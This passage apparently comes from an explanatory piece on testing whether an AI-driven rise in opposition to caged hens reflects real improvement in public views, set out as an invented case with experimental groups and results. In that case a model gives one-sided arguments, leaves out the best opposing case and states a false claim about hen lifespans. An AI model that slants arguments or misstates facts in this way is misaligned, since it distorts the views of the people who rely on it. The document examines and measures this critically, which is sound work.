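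| The shift needs good reasons, but opinion would have gone the other way with the AI, and the shift disappears after the opposing case | People responded to reasons, but the AI's choice of arguments decided the outcome |
| The shift survives the opposing case but disappears when someone corrects a false premise | People reasoned from bad information |
| The shift needs good reasons and survives both the opposing case and the corrections | The shift has a good claim to be an improvement |
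| The AI can move people against cages but not in favour, even with the best arguments it can find | The case against cages is probably stronger, unless people examine it less critically |

In an invented case, conversations with AI do account for the whole ten-point rise. The adviser starts with a sample of the answers people received. Four fifths came from one model, which gave about eight arguments against cages for every two in favour. Experts from both camps agree on a list of twenty arguments of similar strength, twelve against cages and eight in favour, so a fair answer would also have given more arguments against cages, but only six for every four in favour.

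She can't rerun the year, so she recruits adults who rarely use AI and whose opinions still match the public's from a year ago. She assigns them to groups at random and asks for their opinions a month after their conversations.

| What the group heard | Share who think cages wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing about hens | 40% |
| The model's usual answers | 50% |
| The model's verdict without reasons | 43% |
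| Equally long answers with faulty reasons | 44% |
| A version of the model that leaned the other way | 31% |
| The usual answers, then the best case for cages | 45% |
| The usual answers, the best case for cages, then corrections of false claims | 44% |
| The verdict without reasons, then the best case for cages | 40% |

People responded to reasons, since faulty ones produced only 4 of the 10 points. But the result also depended heavily on which side the model chose, because the version that leaned the other way lowered the share to 31%. Half of the original shift disappeared once people heard the best case for cages, which the model had mostly left out. One more point disappeared when the adviser corrected the model's false claim that caged hens live half as long as others.

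Simple trust in the model probably doesn't explain the remaining 4 points. The model's verdict alone had produced a shift of 3 points, but that shift disappeared when people heard the opposing case, while the 4 points remained. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 44%, she would need about 2,400 people in each group. She would also need to vary which side people heard first.

She can tell her government that there is good reason to count about 4 of the 10 points as an improvement, because people kept that view after hearing the other side and learning which facts were wrong. The other 6 depended on what the model left out or got wrong. The people behind those 6 points may still be right about cages, but the way they changed their minds gives no reason to think so. If the model's developer takes the new 50% as a sign of what the public values, it should know that more than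 half of the rise came from its model's omissions and mistakes.
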